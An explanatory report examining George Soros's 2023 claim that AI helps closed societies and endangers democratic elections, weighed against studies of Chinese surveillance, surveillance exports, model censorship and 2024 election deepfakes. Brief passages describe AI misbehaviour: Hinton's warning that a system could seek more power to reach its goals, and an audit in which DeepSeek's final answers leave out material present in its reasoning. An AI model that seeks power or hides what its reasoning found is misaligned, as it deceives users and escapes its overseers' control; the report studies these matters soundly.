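# George Soros's 2023 warnings that AI threatens democracy and elections

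## Who George Soros is and what he said about AI

George Soros is a Hungarian-American investor and philanthropist who founded the Open Society Foundations, an international network of charities that supports human rights, democracy and social reform. In June 2023, at age 92, he published an essay that ranked artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of climate change and Russia's war in Ukraine as a source of the world's troubles. He wrote that AI helps repressive governments watch their citizens, would be dangerous in the 2024 elections in the United States and Britain, and cannot be regulated worldwide. He also wrote that he did not know how to stop it.

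George Soros was born to a Jewish family in Budapest in 1930 and was 13 when Nazi Germany occupied Hungary. His father found false identity papers and hiding places for the family, and Soros (2019) called 1944 the formative experience of his life in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*. He left for London in 1947 and, according to Open Society Foundations' *George Soros*, worked as a railway porter and nightclub waiter to support his studies at the London School of Economics. He moved to the United States in 1956 and in 1970 started his own hedge fund, a private investment fund that can bet on falling as well as rising prices. Its best-known bet, against the British pound in 1992, earned about $1 billion. Lake (2026) reports in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* that Soros has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984, and that *Forbes* estimates he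 has given away 76% of his net worth. His money has also made him a party to the disputes he writes about. He is a large political donor, far-right writers cast him as a puppet master in antisemitic conspiracy theories, and the Trump administration has singled out his family for scrutiny.

Soros took the name of his foundations from the philosopher Karl Popper, his mentor in London. Popper argued that no ideology is the final arbiter of truth, and that societies flourish only under democratic government, with free expression and respect for individual rights. Soros (2023) wrote in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* that the state in an open society exists "to defend the freedom of the individual", while the people in a closed society exist "to serve the interests of the rulers". His fuller 2019 definition of an open society added that the rule of law prevails over rule by one person,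 and that the state protects human rights as well as freedom.

Soros distinguishes open from closed societies by the purpose of the state, not by whether it holds elections, so a country can hold elections and still fit poorly among open societies. In a speech in Munich in February 2023, he gave the example of India, a democracy whose leader, Narendra Modi, "is no democrat". He also conceded that his two categories leave out many countries that avoid aligning with either camp. This gap matters for his later claim that AI favours closed societies over open ones, because it is unclear how AI would affect a country that is partly both.

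### From Davos to Munich

Soros had raised related concerns for years before his 2023 warning, mostly at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers politicians and business leaders each year. In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, Soros (2018) attacked the technology industry, mainly Facebook and Google. He argued that social media companies shape what people think without their noticing, with consequences for "the integrity of elections", and he feared an alliance between authoritarian states and companies rich in personal data. He was already worried about surveillance and elections but did not yet blame AI for either. He mentioned AI only as a new market for the same companies, with driverless cars as the example.

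A year later, on 24 January 2019, Soros made AI the subject of his Davos speech. He warned of the "mortal danger" from the "instruments of control" that machine learning and AI can put in the hands of repressive regimes. He concentrated on China and its planned social credit system, which he described as a central database from which algorithms would judge whether a person threatened the one-party state. He acknowledged that the system was not yet fully operational. He argued that authoritarian regimes have a built-in advantage, partly because they can declare the companies that make such tools "national champions", while open societies need to regulate them. The essay version of the speech is titled *The AI Threat to Open Societies* (2019).

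Soros still had remedies at that time. He wanted Washington to crack down on the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei. He put his hope in the Chinese people and in critics within the Chinese elite, and he imagined a settlement between the United States and China like the one that followed the Second World War.

Soros introduced the word "asymmetric" on 31 January 2022, in a speech at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Soros (2022) said in *George Soros on China* that AI is morally neutral in theory, but in practice it is especially good at producing instruments of control, which help repressive regimes and endanger open societies. He repeated the passage almost word for word on 24 May at a dinner for journalists in Davos, which Euronews (2022) covered. This time AI was part of his explanation of why the tide had turned against open societies after 2001.

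He heavily qualified the claim. Soros (2022) told the dinner that Xi Jinping's China collects personal data to control its citizens more aggressively than any country in history and "ought to benefit" from the new technology, yet it was not benefiting. He argued that dictators rule by intimidation and so make enormous mistakes, the latest being Xi's attempt to suppress Covid by lockdown. On this view, better surveillance does not make up for a ruler's bad judgement. Soros left this qualification out of the June 2023 essay, which made his claim there more sweeping than the one he had defended a year earlier.

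Soros's AI warning comes from his June essay, though people often attribute it to his Munich speech. TUM's *Invitation to the speech of George Soros* (2023) announced a "State of the World address" at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on 16 February 2023, as a side event of the Munich Security Conference, the yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy. Soros opened with what he called a bold assertion that climate change is bringing civilisation close to collapse while two systems of governance fight for global domination. He spent the first part of the speech on the melting Greenland ice sheet and on a plan by the climate scientist David King to brighten the clouds over the Arctic to reflect more sunlight. The published text does not mention AI. The organisers' summary, TUM Speakers Series' *George Soros*, lists climate change, the coming American election, Ukraine and China. No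 transcript of audience questions appears to be public.

A month later, on 16 March, Soros again called climate change the world's "biggest problem" in *Updating my Munich predictions*, and again did not mention AI. ChatGPT had been open to the public for more than three months by then, so its release alone does not explain why AI was at the top of his list by 6 June.

In the Munich speech, Soros also made forecasts about the 2024 presidential election, which he would soon connect with AI. He thought Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was "likely to be the Republican candidate". Donald Trump, whom he called a pitiful figure losing his big donors, might then run as a third-party candidate, which would give the Democrats a landslide. Soros added that he might be "just a little bit biased". Trump instead won the Republican nomination and then the presidency. Soros had followed and funded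 American politics for decades, so this error is a reason to judge his forecasts about AI by their arguments and give little weight to his reputation for predicting markets.

### Hinton and the sorcerer's apprentice

Soros built the June essay around "polycrisis", a word he took from the economic historian Adam Tooze for several crises that happen at the same time and affect one another. He put AI first among the causes, climate change second and the invasion of Ukraine third. He said Geoffrey Hinton had impressed him. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, underlies today's language models. He had left Google that spring to speak openly about the risks of AI.

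Soros quoted Geoffrey Hinton at some length. Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence in "between five and 20 years", or between 2028 and 2043. He thought such a system would soon work out that it could achieve its goals better by becoming more powerful, and he warned in particular against fully autonomous weapons. He had also changed his mind and now suspected that what goes on in these systems may be better than what goes on in the brain.

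All this reminded Soros of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Goethe's poem of 1797. In his retelling, the apprentice uses magic words on a broom to get out of sweeping the floor, cannot make it stop fetching water, and floods the house. In Goethe's poem, the old sorcerer then comes home and sends the broom back to its corner with a word. Soros leaves out this ending, and the omission fits his view that nobody is coming who can bring AI under control.

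Hinton's judgement is real evidence about what neural networks can do and how fast they improve, especially because he changed his mind against the interest of his own life's work. It gives Soros a reason to move AI up the list that he did not have in March. But the dangers in the quoted passages are machines that outgrow human control and weapons that act on their own, which threaten Beijing as much as Washington. Nothing Soros quotes from Hinton addresses whether AI favours closed societies or how it would affect an election. For the claim about closed societies, Soros relied on his own argument from 2019 and 2022, repeating the same sentence about instruments of control.

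The two lines of thought are also in tension, because a surveillance system helps a ruler only while it obeys, and the broom in the poem has stopped obeying. Both dangers could be real, either at different times or in different kinds of system. But Soros did not distinguish between them, and a reader could come away thinking that Hinton had endorsed the political claim.

Soros was also imprecise about who released ChatGPT. He wrote that Microsoft had made it available "through an associated company called OpenAI". OpenAI developed and released the chatbot itself, and TUM (2023), reporting a visit by OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman two weeks before the essay, described the release as OpenAI's decision. Microsoft was OpenAI's main corporate backer, which probably explains the error. His argument does not depend on this detail, but the error suggests that he did not know the industry closely.

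### "Nothing to do with reality"

Soros also had a philosophical objection, based on an idea he has held since his student days. He argues that people want to understand the world as observers and to change it in their favour as participants, and that these two aims interfere with each other. In Munich he had illustrated this by comparing astronomy with the study of society. Astronomers can check their predictions against the movement of the stars, which their beliefs don't affect, while students of society have to check theirs against the behaviour of people who already act on an imperfect understanding of their situation. Soros applied the idea to markets under the name "reflexivity", arguing that investors' mistaken beliefs move prices and the changed prices then influence what investors believe.

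In the June essay, he gave the idea a moral side. He wrote that he had found the world hard to understand and looked to reality for moral guidance, and that the distinction between the two aims allowed him to tell right from wrong. He did not explain how. The most likely reading is that it is honest to let the facts correct a convenient belief and dishonest to misrepresent them to suit an interest.

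Soros said that AI destroyed this scheme because "it has absolutely nothing to do with reality". AI "creates its own reality", he said, and when that reality fails to match the real world, which happens "quite often", people discard the result as a hallucination. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case or book that does not exist.

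Hallucination is a real fault and was common in 2023, but Soros's conclusion that AI has no relation to reality does not follow from it. People call a statement a hallucination after comparing it with the world and finding that it does not fit, and that comparison makes sense only if other statements from the same system do fit. Soros concedes this by saying that the failures happen "quite often" rather than always. If AI's output had no relation to reality, it would be right only by accident, and nobody would bother to name the failures.

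A better version of the objection can be drawn from Nowotny and Metakides (2023), *ChatGPT and a possible new online world*, a lecture given ten weeks before the essay appeared. It described ChatGPT as a system that chooses words by statistical probability and has no understanding of questions, answers or facts. If that is right, the model's contact with the world comes second-hand, through the training texts the lecture listed, which were Wikipedia, collections of books, and web pages. People wrote those texts, mostly about real things, so a model that learns their patterns picks up much that is true, along with the errors, and has no independent way to tell them apart. This makes its relation to reality indirect and unreliable, which is a serious flaw but not the same as having no relation to reality at all.

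The complaint has also weakened with time. Nowotny and Metakides wrote "no reasoning" about a chatbot of early 2023. Developers have since trained models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and connected them to search engines and other tools. Both changes allow models to be corrected by something outside their own text, and Soros had said AI lacked this correction by reality.

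Taken literally, Soros's claim that AI has nothing to do with reality conflicts with his own political argument about surveillance. A camera network that identifies a dissident in a crowd is useful to a government because it usually gets the right person. If AI had nothing to do with reality, it would be a poor instrument of control, and the "mortal threat" to open societies would be limited to the fear that unreliable surveillance can also cause.

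Soros could have made a better argument from reflexivity. If beliefs shape events, then a machine that easily produces convincing falsehoods can change what happens by changing what people believe, whether or not it understands anything. This argument requires only that AI output is sometimes false and often persuasive. It leads directly to the essay's worry about faked election material, but Soros did not make the connection.

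### What he said he did not know

Soros wrote in the essay that he was "instinctively opposed" to AI in general but did not know how it could be stopped, adding, "Right now, nobody else does either". He also asked what could be done about disinformation (false content spread to deceive) and deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings of real people) in the 2024 elections, and replied, "I don't have the answer". These admissions were a retreat from 2019, when he had listed remedies.

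Both admissions concern how to counter the threat from AI, but Soros was certain about the threat itself. He wrote that nobody can predict where AI will take the world, and in the next sentence that "we can be sure of one thing", namely that it helps closed societies. He also wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" play an important part in the elections. He could point to four years of argument for the claim about closed societies, but for the claim about elections he gave only the observation that AI is good at making fakes and that many people would want to misuse it.

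The press mostly republished or summarised the essay. Project Syndicate, which distributes commentaries to newspapers around the world, published it first, and the Irish Examiner, India's DT Next and The Jordan Times were among the papers that reprinted it. Mollman (2023), in *George Soros says A.I. threatens democracies and helps authoritarians*, summarised it for *Fortune* on 1 July, largely in Soros's own words and without testing the claims. Mollman began by writing that Soros "doubts artificial intelligence can be stopped", which goes a little further than Soros's own position that he did not know how to stop it. The article also reported that Soros had handed control of his foundations to his son Alex in June, the month of the essay.

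Soros seems to have published nothing on AI since his essay of 6 June 2023. That essay was the newest of the 119 commentaries listed on Project Syndicate's page *George Soros* in September 2025, and it was still at the top of the *Essays* list on his own website in July 2026. He may have spoken about AI in private or in an interview that drew little notice, but he has not publicly revised his warning in light of the 2024 elections or developments in AI since.

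## Does AI favour closed societies over open ones?

Soros made his political case against AI in two sentences of the June essay. Soros wrote that AI "helps closed societies and poses a mortal threat to open societies", and gave surveillance as the reason. With the unstated part filled in, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is especially good at producing instruments of control, Soros's phrase for technologies with which rulers watch and steer their subjects.
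2. Rulers of closed societies gain more from these instruments than open societies gain from AI.
3. Therefore, AI threatens open societies.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false. If the police in a Chinese city can recognise every face on the street, its residents are less free, but that alone does not harm anyone in Ohio or Lyon. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of how the harm spreads from closed societies to open ones.

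AI could favour closed societies in at least four ways. Closed societies might use it to grow strong enough to defeat or intimidate open ones. They might sell AI surveillance tools to weak democracies, which then slide into autocracy. Elected governments might use the same tools on their own citizens. Or AI-made disinformation might damage public debate in open societies, while closed societies censor it.

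Soros's argument relied mostly on competition between closed and open societies. In 2019 he said that "national champion" status had helped some Chinese state-owned firms catch up with the multinational giants and even surpass them. In the same speech he said that China wanted to dictate the rules of the digital economy by "dominating the developing world with its new platforms and technologies". He thought this threatened the freedom of the internet directly and open society only indirectly. In his 2023 essay he treated disinformation as a problem for the coming elections and did not connect it to the advantage he saw for closed societies.

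Soros did not discuss elected governments using AI tools on their own citizens, though he came close in January 2022, when he said the coronavirus had legitimised "the use of personal data for public control purposes". Democracies had also collected such data during the pandemic, but he treated the change only as a gain for repressive regimes.

### How AI makes surveillance cheaper

Without AI, a state that monitors its people needs staff to watch screens, read letters and write up files. AI takes over much of this work at four stages: collecting data, recognising faces or the meaning of text, flagging people or events, and acting on those flags.

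China began by collecting data. The newsletter writer netaskari, in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, traces this to a 2017 campaign that pushed the country's fragmented provincial police bureaus to digitise and merge their records. Officers could then query the combined data, watch live feeds or search for patterns that might predict trouble. The range of sources has since grown. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions have proposed feeding AI policing models with inputs including street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services.

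Recognition software turns this material into information about particular people. Facial-recognition software converts a face into a string of numbers and looks for the closest match among the strings on file, so one system can check a crowd against millions of people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a contract that a city police department in Heilongjiang province, in north-east China, signed in August 2018 for a system to cover at least 30 million people. Language models can sort posts by meaning, so they can catch criticism that avoids every banned word.

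China Media Project describes a patent for a system that flags incidents to the police as soon as they start to develop. If the system misses one, it reviews the video and sound recordings to improve its detection.

Acting on the flags still takes people, because software can delete a post but an officer has to question the person who wrote it. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Surveillance can also suppress speech without an officer's involvement. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites earlier research on "chilling effects", in which people censor themselves when they believe someone is monitoring them.

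Cheaper surveillance can also lead a state to try to police more. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, discuss a Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026 and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. They argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce so broad a law. This is a prediction, not a measurement, but it shows how the labour needed for enforcement once protected private life even under repressive governments.

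### Dossiers made with an American chatbot

One recent case shows most of these stages. In September 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that had used Anthropic's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises the disclosure.

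The operators gathered dates and places of birth, immigration dates, social media accounts, and floor plans and photographs of religious buildings. They monitored Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and foreign ones such as Instagram, X and Facebook. They had Claude turn this kind of material into personal dossiers, daily briefings and investigative "clue reports", which flag people for investigators to look at next. Human Rights in China does not report any arrest or raid that followed.

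The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan government in exile, Falun Gong practitioners and organisers of commemorations of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Many of them lived outside China, some in democracies. Soros did not mention that a closed society's government can use AI to pursue its critics across borders, and so make people in an open society less free without defeating that society or selling it anything.

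But the operators depended on a model from an open society, and its maker, Anthropic, found and stopped them after about eight months. Anthropic could do this only because it could see how people used its service. A security agency that runs a model on its own computers faces no such check.

### Does the surveillance work?

Buying surveillance equipment shows only that officials expect it to work. *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the most careful attempt to measure its effect. It matches news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a district usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

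This result creates a problem for anyone who wants to know whether AI reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police department controls. They let a statistical procedure choose the combinations of weather conditions, and of unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, that best predicted local unrest. Then they tested whether "conducive" weather led to less unrest in places whose police already owned more AI. Leaving out the controls, their equation is:

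Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI)

All quantities are in standard deviations from the average, and AI means the stock that the police had bought by the previous quarter. The economists estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation of weather conducive to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by at least half when police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, but cameras on their own did not reduce unrest.

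AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the police AI result arose simply because the places buying it were richer or better run. The main estimate is fairly imprecise. In the basic version it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%, but it reaches the 5% level when the economists control for population. The unrest figures also depend on what journalists reported. The economists explicitly declined to conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

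They also found an effect in the other direction. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The likely reasons are money and access to police data. This is the best evidence for Soros's point about national champions, because it shows repression helping an industry to innovate.

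The study ends before language models became widely available, and the newer evidence on them mostly concerns censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model rarely refused politically sensitive questions. But its final answers often left out material that had appeared in the reasoning, especially on governance, civic rights and public mobilisation, and some repeated phrases from official propaganda. Users have less reason to suspect censorship when they see a fluent answer than when they see a blocked page.

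In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to images and found that Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. They used 200 images, according to StratNews Global. They also traced the use of AI through policing, courts and prisons. These audits establish that the censorship exists but do not measure whether it changes what Chinese citizens believe or do, so the evidence for language models is weaker than the evidence for facial recognition.

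### The export of surveillance

Beraja, Kao and the same two colleagues later studied whether China's surveillance technology spreads abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

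They compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, to separate a preference for surveillance technology from general trade patterns. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other high-technology exports. American exports showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, but no more of its other advanced technologies.

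In the sample of the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made more import deals for surveillance AI in absolute terms, 18.2 against 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. The economists used the relative comparison because mature democracies are richer and buy more technology of most kinds. Still, the totals show that demand for these tools is not limited to closed societies.

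In autocracies and weak democracies, imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions. This is the closest the evidence comes to a mechanism by which AI helps close a partly open society. It does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is already harassing its opposition also has reason to buy cameras. The economists found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that imported the technology. A democracy with working courts and a free press may be able to own these tools without becoming less open, at least over the period they studied.

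### Can AI mislead a dictator?

Soros qualified his own view in 2022, saying that Xi Jinping's mistakes would cancel the benefits of surveillance. This qualification depends on what information reaches Xi. At the Hoover Institution, Soros said of him that "nobody dares to tell him what he doesn't want to hear".

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* the same year that AI could make a dictator's ignorance worse. Democracies learn about their errors from elections and open criticism. An autocrat who has suppressed both may turn to AI for information about the public, but the AI learns from data that censorship and fear have already distorted. Its output then confirms what the ruler wanted to believe while appearing objective.

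Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed in 2021 that censorship can affect AI through its training data. They compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The version trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy with more negative words.

How much this weakens Soros's argument depends on the task. A system that identifies protesters can work well in a country where nobody speaks freely, because censorship does not alter photographs of faces and police usually find out when a match is wrong. A system that estimates whether people support a lockdown has no comparable check. AI can therefore help a ruler control the population without helping him govern it better. The DeepSeek audit also suggests a way around part of the problem. If the sensitive material appears in the model's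 reasoning and is missing only from its answers, officials with an unfiltered version might learn things that the public cannot. They still could not learn opinions that people were too frightened to express anywhere.

Soros's own test case, China's "zero Covid" policy, supports both sides. In May 2022 he predicted that Xi would never reverse the policy, because he believed Xi could not admit a mistake, and that Xi might not get a third term. Xi secured the third term in October. Protests against the lockdowns broke out in several Chinese cities in November, and the government abandoned the policy in December. China's extensive surveillance had not prevented the error or stopped the protests, but Xi remained in power.

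The organisation of China's security services is a further limit. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe AI-enabled policing as the Communist Party's way of working around a fragmented bureaucracy, which Xi has not unified despite centralising political authority over internal security. They warn that this may create new vulnerabilities even as the Party tries to remove old ones.

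China's rulers also see AI as a danger to themselves. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that AI can produce persuasive, human-sounding discourse so cheaply that it could threaten the Party's hold on power. A security ministry has an interest in finding threats, but the censors have acted on the same worry. Human Rights in China cites official figures of more than 5.61 million items removed in a campaign against AI-generated content. Closed societies have more means to suppress such material than open ones, but they also have more to fear from it, because open societies already live with public criticism of their governments.

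### What open societies gain and risk

Soros said little about how AI benefits open societies, although his comparison with closed societies depends on those benefits. At Hoover he said the strength of open societies was their ability to "unleash the creative and innovative energies of people", which is a reason to expect them to do well with a new technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues note that innovation can strengthen democracies too, and give the example of American military research that led to the internet.

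A ruler gains power over his subjects, while an open society may gain medicines, productivity or military strength. These gains are hard to compare, and none of these studies uses a common measure for them, so Soros's claim that AI favours closed societies on balance remains a judgement. The claim is much more plausible for surveillance alone than for AI as a whole, which is what he wrote about.

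Soros overlooked the risk that AI could strengthen authoritarian practices within democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that such practices are not confined to authoritarian states, and that AI extends their reach, cuts their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them, but does not create them. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, presents China as a warning to democracies of how quickly powerful models can be put to use in policing and censorship when commercial incentives and state priorities align.

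Choosing models from democratic countries would not remove this risk. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China for authoritarian tendencies. All of them showed substantial tendencies, and country of origin did not predict their strength. Simple authoritarian instructions from the operator greatly increased these tendencies, and only two models resisted. The tests measured only the models' answers, but they suggest that who operates a model matters more than where it was built.

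The evidence therefore supports Soros's first premise, that AI produces effective instruments of control. That evidence is good for facial recognition in China and thinner for language models. His second premise, that closed societies gain more than open ones, has not been tested by comparing the two and is probably too broad. The threat to open societies is best documented in the cases Soros discussed least: weak democracies that buy surveillance tools during unrest, and exiles and religious groups whom a foreign state can now investigate more cheaply. "Mortal threat" goes well beyond what these studies have found for established democracies, where the danger depends heavily on whether courts, legislatures and voters limit how governments use the tools.

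## The warning about the 2024 elections and what happened

In the June 2023 essay, Soros called the coming elections a problem that "cannot wait". He wrote that AI would "undoubtedly play an important role" in the 2024 American general election and, most likely, in a British one, and that this role was "unlikely to be anything but dangerous". He argued that AI made fakes easy to produce and that many people were ready to misuse it, but he did not predict a specific outcome.

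The warning could therefore mean at least four things: that fakes might circulate, that they might change how some people vote, that they might change who wins, or that they might erode trust so that voters stop believing even true information. Researchers can test the first by counting fakes. Testing the second requires comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and the third also depends on how close the race was. Trust can fall even when fakes are rare, as long as people believe they are common.

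The fear was common at the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he worried about AI systems manipulating voters before the next election. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) cites a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2024 in which nearly eight times as many Americans expected mostly bad uses of AI in the election as expected mostly good ones.

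### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented attempt to mislead voters with AI took place on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in which a party's supporters choose their candidate. Thousands of people received a recorded call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them not to vote.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from subpoenaed emails and an interview with the organiser, political consultant Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. On the Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and returned two versions just over an hour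 later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the magician said the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make.

Kramer then gave a calling company a list of people likely to vote in the Democratic primary. He had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The company placed 9,581 calls that Sunday evening. The voice claimed that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into their own primary, and said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

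Within minutes, confused recipients began calling the displayed number, and by about eight o'clock the former chair had received 11 calls. The former chair reported the deception to the state's attorney general the next morning, as news coverage began. The magician came forward a month later, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days after that.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was serious. The fine was for using a false caller number, so the FCC could have imposed the same fine if Kramer had hired a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls onto the network, settled for $1 million.

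In the criminal case, however, a jury cleared Kramer of all 22 charges in June 2025, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI and called the stunt "my one good deed this year". That explanation fits poorly with his conduct at the time. He sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

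In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear in a civil case. He told reporters he would not pay that sum or the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The League of Women Voters, which brought the case, says the judgment also permanently bars him from sending similar deceptive AI robocalls.

The case proves that one person with a few hundred dollars could do what Soros feared, but not that the call worked. It did not change the result, since Biden won the primary on write-in votes, and no one has measured how many people stayed home. To be fooled, a recipient also had to believe that the president was calling in person to discourage voting.

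### What researchers counted in 2024

Britain voted on 4 July. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, monitored the campaign and found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. They found 11 more in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*.

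These cases varied widely in purpose. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that networks linked to the Russian state had used xenophobic AI images on Facebook pages, while British users made deepfakes of politicians to mock them and derail discussion. People also made deepfake pornography of female politicians. Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office, a harm to democracy that a count of changed votes would not include.

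*How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* (2024), a summary of the institute's report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says the US election had far more viral AI disinformation than the year's earlier elections, though the volume was still fairly moderate. The most common type was the smear, such as a video in which Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, appeared to make derogatory remarks about Trump.

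The researchers also traced three of the best-known AI fakes, which spread through accounts with large audiences. One was a parody video of Harris. The ten most influential accounts sharing it all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views, and none looked like a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another was a fake image of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump. The ten most influential accounts sharing it included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all of which were trying to expose it.

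Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported the lowest figures. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a reassuring answer, and the figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine on its own platforms. Clegg acknowledged that fake videos about the American election, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead. Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American politicians in the month before election day, which shows there was demand for fakes, though some of the requests were presumably jokes.

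The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every case in a worldwide database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates had used AI to translate speeches, for example, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid reprisals. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a photo editor or a voice actor to create the same deception without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

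Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, which counted "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election. A cheap fake is a deception made with ordinary tools, such as a real video slowed down so that Harris seemed to slur her words. PolitiFact notes that two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign, that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

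### Why a low count proves little

These counts show that fakes circulated, though fewer than many people expected. They are weaker evidence about how fakes affected votes, because researchers can count only the fakes they notice. Fact-checkers will notice a video that reaches millions of people, but they may miss a voice message in a private group, and a paragraph written by a language model has no visible mark of its origin. *WIRED*'s list had 78 entries, while a similar one kept by the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, had 133 over a longer period. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) describes an earlier Turing Institute study that found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections, but some of the 112 had not yet taken place.

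Standard measures of influence campaigns have the same bias. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses the Breakout Scale, which ranks a campaign by how many platforms it reaches and whether it breaks into mainstream news. The scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but is limited for those that don't. Kramer's robocall targeted a few thousand selected people and would have failed sooner if it had gone viral before the polls opened.

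Counting fakes also treats them all as equal, though one convincing recording just before a close vote could matter more than a thousand crude images. In the American survey that Gilbert + Tobin cite, 48% of respondents said that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This is poor evidence too, because people often misjudge what changed their minds, and some respondents may have become firmer in a choice they had already made.

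Stockwell concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He gave two reasons to think the effect was small: there was little such content, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither measures the effect on votes. The case is clearer for the outcome of the British election, where Labour won by a landslide in seats and AI would have needed a very large effect to change the winner.

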